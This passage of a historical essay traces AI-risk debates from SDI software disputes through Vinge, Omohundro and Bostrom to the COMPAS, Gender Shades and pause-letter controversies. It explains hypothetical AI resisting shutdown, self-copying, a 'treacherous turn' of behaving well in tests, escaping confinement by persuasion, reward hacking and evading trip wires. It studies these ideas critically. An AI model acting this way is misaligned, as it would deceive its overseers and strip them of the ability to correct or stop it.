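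John McCarthy seems to have prepared a blunter reply. A draft that carries his initials, *Statement on SDI* (1985), denies that computer science sets any inherent limit on reliability, and cites AT&T's telephone-switching program, which had close to 50 million lines, as a counterexample. A December version, also called *Statement on SDI* (1985), adds that hardware had failed far more often than software in the space programme, but admits that this impression came from newspapers. The telephone example shows that very large programs can work. But AT&T's engineers could watch their program handle real calls every day and fix its faults, which Parnas said nobody could do with missile defence.

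The two sides also disagreed about what the defence was for. In the 1990 thesis *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams notes that Parnas took Reagan's words literally, while Cohen thought any progress towards a defence would be a major accomplishment. The Eastport Study Group hoped at first only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, and a defence of unknown reliability can do that. Parnas was therefore right about the president's stated goal, but his opponents may have been right about their more modest one. The United States never built the system, so nobody found out how well its software would have worked.

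### Moravec and the race to build successors

Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, thought AI would succeed. In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988), abridged in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competing with them. But he thought we had "very little choice" about building such machines if our culture was to remain viable.

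One of his reasons was that societies that automated would be richer and stronger, so a country that refused would lose to its trading partners or its enemies. His other reason was that a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun would sooner or later destroy a culture that had stopped growing, whereas one that grew fast enough had some chance of surviving forever.

Mathematically, a culture can have a chance of surviving forever if its risk of destruction falls fast enough. If the risk stays at 1 per cent every century, the culture's chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of lasting forever is zero. If growth halves the risk each century, the risks are 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on. These add up to 2 per cent, so the chance of surviving forever is at least 98 per cent.

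This is a reason to grow eventually, but not to hurry. Moravec noted that larger disasters happen less often, so waiting fifty years to make the machines safer would add very little risk from asteroids. If the machines might destroy us, rushing could easily add more risk than it removed. His argument for haste therefore depends on competition. He was also talking about the survival of a culture. As his title suggests, he saw intelligent machines as humanity's children, so he could count a future in which they replaced us as a success.

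### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years. To avoid a moving deadline, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

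He described four ways it might happen:

- Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman themselves.
- Biologists might improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast mainly on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous few decades. He admitted that nobody knew how powerful it needed to be. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people believed, in which case the hardware of the time might be ten billion times too weak. Vinge said that if the singularity was not going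 to happen, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at *x* = 0. Vinge used the word for the point at which our ways of predicting the future stop working, because something more intelligent than us is driving events. Von Neumann had used it similarly in the 1950s, though apparently about ordinary technical progress. Vinge accepted Good's account of machines designing better machines, and saw "no reason" why each step should not come sooner than the last. The gap in Good's argument remains, since later improvements might be harder to find.

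Vinge also overstated how little we could predict. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor thought that even if we were like ants beside superhuman minds, we could still draw simple conclusions about how they would behave. Vinge himself expected them to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

### Confinement and prohibition

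K. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or strict rules so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge thought this was impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. An hour for the masters would then be about 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge argued that the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

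The example assumes that the machine wants to get out, and Vinge, like Good before him, doesn't explain where that wish would come from. It also treats the machine's speed as outside anyone's control, but the people who run a computer can slow it down or pause it. They could also ask it only for answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs. But each of these precautions makes the machine less useful. Vinge made the same point about built-in rules. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would favour the dangerous machines.

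He thought bans would fail for the same reason. Every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages, he wrote, that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected progress towards the singularity to continue even if every government were in deadly fear of it. Norris and Edwards had recommended negotiation in response to the same sort of competition, and there is some historical evidence for both views. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, although each could have gained by having them. That year they also signed a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on an enormous scale. Missile defences are large and much harder to hide than a laboratory, so a ban on AI research would depend heavily on whether inspectors could find the research.

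Vinge thought that if nobody could stop or confine superhuman machines, humanity might go extinct, and that this might not be the worst outcome, pointing to how people treat animals. He still believed that people could influence how the change began, and he recommended more research on combining people with computers, such as chess tournaments for teams of both. He had hoped this would be a safer route, but ended up unsure. A reviewer had warned him that it might create "a rather sinister elite", and he suspected that a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human with evolved instincts for deadly competition.

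The Extropian mailing list, which began in 1991, brought together people interested in such ideas and in using technology to extend life and increase intelligence. *AI Risk & Opportunity* says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later developed ideas from the list in their public writings. The list's early subscribers had agreed to keep their discussions private, so it's hard to establish who first thought of each idea.

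### Why AI research carried on as before

Most AI researchers in the 1980s were busy with expert systems, which companies were buying in large numbers. When they discussed the dangers of their work at all, they treated job losses as a more immediate concern than extinction. Nils Nilsson, a leading researcher at SRI International in California, wrote about jobs in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, a 1984 article in *AI Magazine*.

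Nilsson expected AI to drastically reduce the need for human labour, and thought people should welcome this, since most would rather be doing something other than their jobs. He thought they feared it because they depended on jobs for money and self-worth, so he wanted society to separate income from employment. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had proposed much the same in 1964, but it had claimed that machines were already causing mass unemployment. Nilsson's argument was about what future machines could do, so the recovery of the 1960s doesn't refute it. The difficulty with his proposal is political, because the owners of the machines would have to share the proceeds with people whose work they no longer needed.

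Neither CPSR nor Vinge gave these researchers much reason to work differently. CPSR asked them to turn down money from the military, the dominant funder of American computer science. Its technical argument was that AI was too unreliable for weapons, and a researcher could agree with that and still apply for a grant to make AI more reliable. Finn and DuPont describe how CPSR ran short of money as the Cold War ended and turned towards privacy and civil liberties.

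Vinge's warning seemed remote to people whose programs failed outside a narrow subject. Parnas remarked that discussions of expert systems always cited the same success, a program that worked out configurations for VAX computers. He had read that even this program had become a nightmare to maintain. In the late 1980s many companies lost interest in expert systems, the market for specialized AI computers collapsed, and DARPA cut its spending on AI. This was the field's second major loss of support, after the cuts of the 1970s. Many researchers stopped using the name "artificial intelligence" and worked on narrower problems, such as speech recognition, where they could measure their progress. Extravagant promises had damaged the field again, and a warning about superhuman machines sounded just as extravagant.

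## 2000 to 2016: concern about advanced AI becomes a research subject

At the end of the 1990s, warnings about superhuman machines came mostly from a few roboticists and science-fiction writers, and hardly anyone did research on preventing those dangers. Over the following years, several writers worked out how a machine might do great harm without malice, and AI began to work much better. By the middle of 2016, a group that included researchers at Google and OpenAI had published a list of experiments for making learning systems safer.

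### Joy's essay and the Singularity Institute

Bill Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) might drive humanity to extinction. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of computers, because he was a cofounder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, and had written software that helped to build the Internet.

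Joy's unease began in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage arguing that people might leave more and more decisions to machines, because the machines made better ones, until turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy saw some merit in this, although its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. The passage resembles Good's story of 1970, but it doesn't require the machines to try to keep power.

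Joy thought the three technologies were especially dangerous because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a robot could make more robots. He expected computers in 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought this might make an intelligent robot possible. He wrote that a robot species would then be only a small step away.

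Both steps are doubtful. People could have faster hardware and still not know how to design an intelligent machine, and a robot, unlike a virus, needs mines and factories to reproduce. Joy treated copying over computer networks as a nuisance that could at worst take down a network, although a program is far easier to copy than a robot.

He saw only one realistic remedy, "relinquishment", which meant giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His models were the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the 1972 treaty banning them, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. He admitted that inspection would be harder for commercial technologies. In July, Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted that the essay was getting "a lot of buzz". But it gave AI researchers little to do except stop, and they continued their work.

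In the same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the opposite aim of making superhuman AI arrive sooner. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He later decided this was wrong, because a machine could understand morality and still pursue something else. By 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, its main concern was managing the risks. It began organizing a conference on the future of AI in 2006 and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

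### Why a chess robot might resist its off switch

Samuel had objected in 1960 that a machine has no will of its own, and neither Good nor Vinge had explained why a machine would try to avoid shutdown or escape confinement. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered an explanation that doesn't require a will. He argued that sufficiently powerful systems with very different goals would share certain subgoals, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources.

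Omohundro's example was a robot that only plays chess. Suppose it gets one point for every game it wins and would win 1,000 games next year, but its operators plan to turn it off tonight, so it would win none. If disabling the switch takes time in which it could have won 20 games, it still comes out 980 points ahead. Even an attempt with a one-in-twenty chance of success gains it 30 points on average, an expected 50 minus the 20 it gives up by trying. The robot could also win more games by copying itself onto ten other computers, and its goal gives it no reason not to break into them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

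The robot would also protect its goal, because it would win fewer games of chess if its programmers changed the goal to checkers. Omohundro discussed some exceptions, one of which depends on how the programmers write the goal. If they tell the robot to maximize the number stored in its memory as "games won", it can increase that number without playing.

In Samuel's terms, these are all subsidiary intentions, which follow from the programmer's aim. Omohundro therefore showed that a machine could be dangerous even if Samuel was right that it had no will of its own.

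The argument still depends on what kind of goal the robot has. A program built to find the best move in the current position gains nothing from later games. Omohundro thought that economic pressure and self-improvement would push systems towards consistent, far-sighted choices. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste money travelling in circles for ever, so it would have reason to correct its preferences. But this is only a reason to be consistent, and a perfectly consistent system can have a goal that doesn't extend beyond the next move.

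### Why it is hard to write down a safe goal

It is hard to fix the robot's goal by adding penalties and prohibitions. If its designers deducted 10,000 points for touching the off switch, the robot might persuade the operators not to use the switch, or build a second robot without the penalty. If the designers forbade it to harm people, they would have to specify whether harm includes lying, or taking electricity that a hospital will need next week.

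Yudkowsky argued that adding a short list of values to a machine's goals wouldn't be enough. In a 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", and in later essays, he wrote that people value many things that don't reduce to a simple principle, and that leaving out even one could ruin the result. If the designers remembered happiness but forgot that people dislike endless repetition, a powerful machine might give everyone the same pleasant hour for ever. Wiener had already warned that machines follow instructions literally, and Yudkowsky added a reason why more careful wording probably wouldn't help.

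Yudkowsky accepted that a machine far cleverer than us would know what we meant, but this would not remove the danger, because the chess robot gets no points for knowing what its designers meant. For that knowledge to help, the designers would have to build a machine whose goal was to find out what people value and act on it, and nobody knew how to do that reliably.

### Bostrom's combined argument

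The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, joined these arguments to Good's in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One of his premises was that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so the chess robot would not outgrow chess as it became cleverer. He also tried to state what an intelligence explosion would require:

speed of improvement = design effort ÷ difficulty of further improvement

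Once a machine does most of its own design work, the effort going into improving it grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty of improving it stays the same, its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If the difficulty rises as fast as the effort, its intelligence grows only by a constant amount in each interval. This makes the gap in Good's argument clear but doesn't close it. Bostrom gave reasons to think that the difficulty might be low at the crucial stage, but nobody had measured it.

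The most original part of the case is that testing, the obvious safeguard against a badly stated goal, may fail. Suppose the chess robot understands that it is still too weak to resist, and that its designers will reprogram it if it tries. It will win more games in the long run if it lets them turn it off during the tests and waits until it is strong enough to stop them. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". If the designers think the robot has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and safe and dangerous robots would both pass the test, the chance is still one in ten after it passes.

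A machine would have to be quite capable before it could deceive anyone in this way, so weaker machines might try it clumsily and give the designers some warning. The case also depends on four steps: someone builds a machine with far-reaching goals, gets the goals wrong, fails to notice, and can't stop it once it acts. If each step has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of all four is about 24 per cent. That is much less certain than the outcome sounds when told as a single story, but it is still an enormous risk.

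### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society for AI researchers, had considered these matters before Bostrom's book appeared. In 2008 its president set up a panel of leading researchers to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

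*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report by the panel's co-chairs, described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". The panelists were also sceptical about large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three subgroups suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer problems. Even so, the panelists agreed that more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable to minimize unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

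The report is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought, but it gives few reasons for their scepticism. The clearest is that the biologists of 1975 had faced sudden advances, whereas AI researchers called their field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". That was a fair reason not to expect an intelligence explosion soon, though it was little guide to what would happen if progress sped up.

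The panel had more concrete worries about the shorter term. It discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and what might happen when machines show feelings they don't have. It also imagined malicious software that would use AI to learn about people over a long period and then secretly act against them. The co-chairs knew of no such software in 2009, but thought it wise to prepare for it.

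### Too distant, too human, no mechanism

Many researchers thought advanced AI was too far away to worry about. In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark replied in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that experts had been confidently wrong before. The physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They added that people insure their houses without expecting a fire, and that a non-negligible chance of developing advanced AI was likewise enough to justify a modest research budget.

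The comparison with insurance is a better reply than the example of Rutherford, because many other sceptics turned out to be right, and in AI it was usually the enthusiasts who got the dates wrong. But the comparison supports only precautions that sacrifice little. It would not justify the relinquishment Joy proposed, which would also mean giving up the benefits of AI.

Others thought the fear came from mistaking machines for people. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a good answer to Wiener's comparison with Greek slaves. Omohundro invited the same criticism by writing of "drives" and sociopaths, but his argument requires only a goal that the machine can't achieve when it is off, not ambition or fear of death. Bostrom could also reply that assuming a very intelligent machine would be kind is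 just as human-centred.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled audience members who stood up red in the face and screamed at him. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding his point.

The objection that the argument lacks a mechanism is harder to answer. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a later post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, explains it well with the example of a chess program, which searches only among chess moves and whose goal has no meaning outside that search. More computing power will make the program search more moves, but those moves will never include disabling a switch.

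This is right about ordinary chess programs, and it makes Omohundro's example misleading. His argument applies to a system that can represent itself, its off switch and the effects of its actions on both, and in 2008 nobody had built a general-purpose system like that. But designers don't always know what solutions a search can find. In one experiment, researchers tried to produce a circuit that kept time, using a program that repeatedly altered circuits and kept the best ones. The program instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The circuit had no plan, but the search had found a kind of solution the researchers hadn't considered.

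### Deep learning and the open letter

After a disappointing period, AI progress sped up in the 2010s. In 2012 a neural network with many layers won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and this approach, called deep learning, soon spread through the field. The London company DeepMind combined it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more. Its programs learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one.

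These systems were nowhere near AGI, but they made the warnings easier to take seriously, partly because progress was fast and partly because a programmer who writes a reward for a learning system faces Wiener's problem directly. The program may get the reward in a way the programmer didn't intend.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". More than 8,000 people signed it. The letter came with the research agenda by Russell and colleagues, which sorted the ways a system can fail into four groups. Engineers may build the system incorrectly, build the wrong system, leave it open to attackers, or be unable to correct it afterwards.

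A mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements does not show that the requirements are right, as Parnas had pointed out about missile defence. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again.

Omohundro's subgoals appear in the agenda's long-term part. Russell and colleagues recommended work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist when people shut them down or changed their goals. They also wanted research on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend. One approach was to let the system infer people's preferences from their behaviour, since writing them all down might be impossible. Nobody was close to being able to translate even the law literally into a goal, and such a translation would work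 badly because judges and officials interpret the law with human values in mind.

Someone who thought Bostrom was wrong could still sign the letter, because its agenda also covered unemployment, privacy, weapons and the liability of self-driving cars. This breadth let researchers support safety work without joining a side, but it also means the 8,000 signatures are not a count of people who feared superintelligence. The letter soon led Elon Musk to give the institute $10 million for research, and one of the resulting grants supported Paul Christiano, an author of the decade's most influential list of safety problems.

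### Old warnings as experiments

That list came out in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that came from poor design. They thought stories about superintelligence could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and illustrated their five problems with an office-cleaning robot. Each has at least a rough forerunner:

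| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Closest earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean | Johnson and Kobler's computer, which plans a cheap highway and ignores its ugliness |
| Reward hacking (specification gaming) | Disable its own vision, because it gets a reward when it sees no mess | Wiener's war game, which the machine wins on points while the country perishes |
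| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because people can't check every decision | Wiener's operators, who understand a fast machine too late (a loose match) |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop | Wiener's point that a machine can't learn nuclear war by fighting one |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | Parnas's enemy, who brings new decoys on the day of battle |

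The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" do not include Good's intelligence explosion. The paper mentions resistance to shutdown only in passing, though it notes that a machine whose reward depends on a person might have an incentive to coerce that person.

The work was new mainly in its detail. To prevent side effects, for example, designers could deduct points from a robot whenever the room differs from its starting state. But then the robot would lose points when someone else moved a chair, so it would put the chair back or stop people from moving it. A better rule compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing. This rule also fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing may mean dropping it. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a simulated room full of vases, arranged differently each time, to test whether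 a program could learn to avoid breaking them without instructions about vases.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed modest tests for problems such as oversight and distributional shift. For oversight, researchers could show a program its reward in only a tenth of its practice runs and see whether it learned nearly as fast as it did when shown every reward. For distributional shift, they could train a speech recognizer on clear recordings, give it noisy or accented speech, and check whether it reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong, since existing systems often made mistakes with high confidence.

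Researchers could do this work without believing in superintelligence, and they took it up. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and describes a later set of small simulated worlds, including one that tests whether a program can reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the five problems to introduce AI safety, alongside a later survey that adds monitoring and effects on society.

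Small experiments are less informative about Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a program that can't tell it is in a test can't behave well just to pass. Amodei and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they suggested "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a program could exploit but shouldn't. If it did, its operators would notice and stop it. They conceded that a capable enough system might recognize the trip wire, leave it alone, and do harm less obviously.

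## 2014 to 2026: present harm and long-term risk as rival concerns

In May 2016, a month before Amodei and colleagues published their list of safety problems, the American news organization ProPublica reported that a program which helped courts decide whom to keep in jail was biased against Black defendants. The two publications came from groups of researchers that had little to do with each other. One group, whose field is usually called AI safety, took up the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom about machines more capable than people. The other studied harm from systems already in use, usually under the name AI ethics. Its concerns predate that name, and Müller notes that when governments and companies began to process data by computer in the 1960s, ethicists worried about privacy, data security and the power that comes with information. By 2023 some of the best-known researchers in AI ethics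 thought that warnings about extinction were distracting the public from people AI was already hurting.

### The COMPAS score

The American company Northpointe sold courts a program called COMPAS, which used a defendant's answers to a questionnaire to score their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases and searched public records for new offences that had led to a jail booking. They had at least two years of records for 7,214 people. They treated any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labelled medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

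| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a score of 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a score of 4 or less | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a score of 5 or more, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

A Black defendant who stayed out of trouble was thus almost twice as likely as a white one to have received a bad score.

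Northpointe, which now belongs to Equivant, rejected the accusation. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* argued that the reporters had used measures that ignore how often each group reoffends. Northpointe had a product to defend, but it was right that a bad score meant about the same for both groups by the measure it preferred, which is in the last row of the table.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a program can't make the last row equal and also equalize the first two if one group reoffends more often than the other. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags. Then

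share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 40 in the second will reoffend. In each group, the program flags 60 per cent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of those it flags reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40 per cent of the 50 who will not reoffend. In the second it flags 40 people, 16 of them wrongly, which is 27 per cent of the 60 who will not reoffend. In the Broward data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a score that satisfied Northpointe's measure could not also satisfy ProPublica's.

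Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a given score cannot mean the same chance of reoffending in both groups while reoffenders have the same average score in both groups and non-reoffenders do too. The proof applies equally to human judges and software.

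ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the mistake raised the measured rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but had little effect on the first two rows of the table. The main dispute was whether it matters more that a score of 7 means the same for everyone, as a judge wants, or that defendants who won't reoffend all face the same risk of jail, as those defendants want. The proofs also take the recorded rates of reoffending as given, but those rates are based on arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in recorded rates between the groups comes from policing.

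*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a partial solution that gives courts a score with the same meaning for both groups, and a separate recommendation with the same error rates for both. But by Chouldechova's equation, a "high risk" recommendation would then be less reliable for the group that reoffends less, which people could still call unfair.

### Faces and language models

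In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini, of MIT's Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They first examined two existing collections of test photographs and found that about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in the other had lighter skin. So they made their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified the skin types.

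The programs were wrong 6 to 12 per cent of the time overall, but 21 to 35 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men. IBM's program had an error rate of 12.1 per cent overall, 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.3 per cent for lighter-skinned men, so a customer who saw only the overall figure would not have known about the difference.

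The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and members of parliament had many skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes about the South African men or lighter-skinned women, but it got 24 per cent of the darker-skinned women wrong. Photo quality was not the main cause, but the researchers couldn't say what was because the companies had not described their training data. The study tested only guesses about sex. It did not measure how often the related software that police use misidentifies suspects, where a mistake matters far more.

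Both studies were easier to check than warnings about superintelligence because they counted the mistakes of existing systems. Critics could examine the data and the arithmetic, as they did with ProPublica's.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict words, had become too big. In 2019 Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By 2021 Switch-C, another Google model, had 1.6 trillion. Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that one experiment, which included an automated search for a better design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Most training uses much less energy, and a single run for BERT took about as much as a flight across America. The paper's stronger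 point was that the people harmed by climate change may not benefit from the models. People in the Maldives may lose their islands to the rising sea, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, their language.

They also argued that text from the internet overrepresents young people, rich countries and prejudiced views, and that the collections of training text had grown too large for anyone to know what was in them. They recommended collecting only as much text as researchers could document. They warned that readers would find meaning in fluent text that a program had produced without understanding it, as users of Weizenbaum's ELIZA had done in the 1960s. The complaints about energy, data and misled readers don't depend on whether language models understand anything, which people still dispute.

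Gebru, who helped lead an ethics team at Google, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* reports that Google fired her because she refused to take her name off the paper. Google said she had resigned. The episode probably made it harder for Gebru and her co-authors to trust later warnings from the heads of AI companies.

### The distraction argument

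Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the main complaint against focusing on long-term risk as "deferred justice". Critics say talent, money and attention go to dangers that may never arrive, while people AI is harming now have to wait. Many of these people are already badly off, such as a defendant with a wrong risk score who can't afford a good lawyer.

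Some critics add that talk of extinction flatters AI companies by making their products sound very powerful. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Their companies were among the most likely to build such a system. It is reasonable to ask what executives gain by saying this, but the claim could be true whatever their motives. Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor, also signed. In 1960, by contrast, commercial interest had favored Samuel's reassurances.

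People who defend work on long-term risk reply that both kinds of problem come from systems that their makers can't fully specify or inspect. Microsoft and IBM presumably didn't intend to misclassify darker-skinned women. They sold programs that did well on average, and nobody had specified that they should do well for each group. The courts that used COMPAS wanted accurate predictions, and learned afterwards that "fair" has several conflicting meanings. These are small versions of Wiener's problem of putting the right purpose into a machine.

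This is true of the harms in "Gender Shades" and perhaps of COMPAS, but not of every present harm. A company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them, or pays people low wages to read disturbing text, gets what it intended. A machine that followed its owners' wishes perfectly would not help these artists and workers, who need better laws or stronger unions.

The defenders also argue that neglecting an unlikely catastrophe can do great harm. Suppose AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is then eight million lives, and work that removed a tenth of the risk would save 800,000 on average. But nobody has measured the risk or how much of it such work would remove. A critic who puts the chance at one in a billion gets an expected loss of eight lives, and would sensibly spend the money on something else. The calculation shows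 that a small risk of extinction deserves attention if it is real and if work done now can reduce it, but the critics doubt both.

Roytburg and Miller note a complaint in the other direction, that engineers often find the recommendations of AI ethics too vague to build into a system. A programmer asked for "justice" still doesn't know whether to satisfy Northpointe's measure or ProPublica's. The criticism is fair for some of the work, but Buolamwini and Gebru's advice to report error rates for each group is as easy to follow as any advice in AI safety.

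### The pause letter and the reply

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the open letter of 2015, published another. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprints a passage in which they asked whether we should automate away all jobs, build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, or risk "loss of control of our civilization".

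The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its support, but the paper's authors objected, including Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The four authors published a longer reply on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. DAIR (2023) accused the letter's supporters of "fearmongering and AI hype". The authors argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. They listed three harms they thought the letter ignored: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power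 in a few hands. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted a say for people affected by AI, including gig workers, artists, and immigrants who face automated border controls.

Some of this criticism was too strong. DAIR wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, but also welcomed its proposal for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, which addresses one of the three harms on DAIR's list. Both sides agreed that unelected technology executives should not make these decisions alone. DAIR's criticism of the proposed remedy was stronger. A pause in training new models would have left COMPAS, face recognition and GPT-4 in use, and would not have compensated any artists.

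The reply called the dangers in the letter hypothetical, which they were, and treated that as a reason to set them aside, but it did not show that they were imaginary. Its point about responsibility also does not imply that machines can't get out of control. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory is responsible for the bottles even though he didn't foresee them. Someone could consistently support both the pause and the disclosure rules, and a law requiring companies to open their systems to inspection would have helped with either concern.

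### Whether one worry drives out the other

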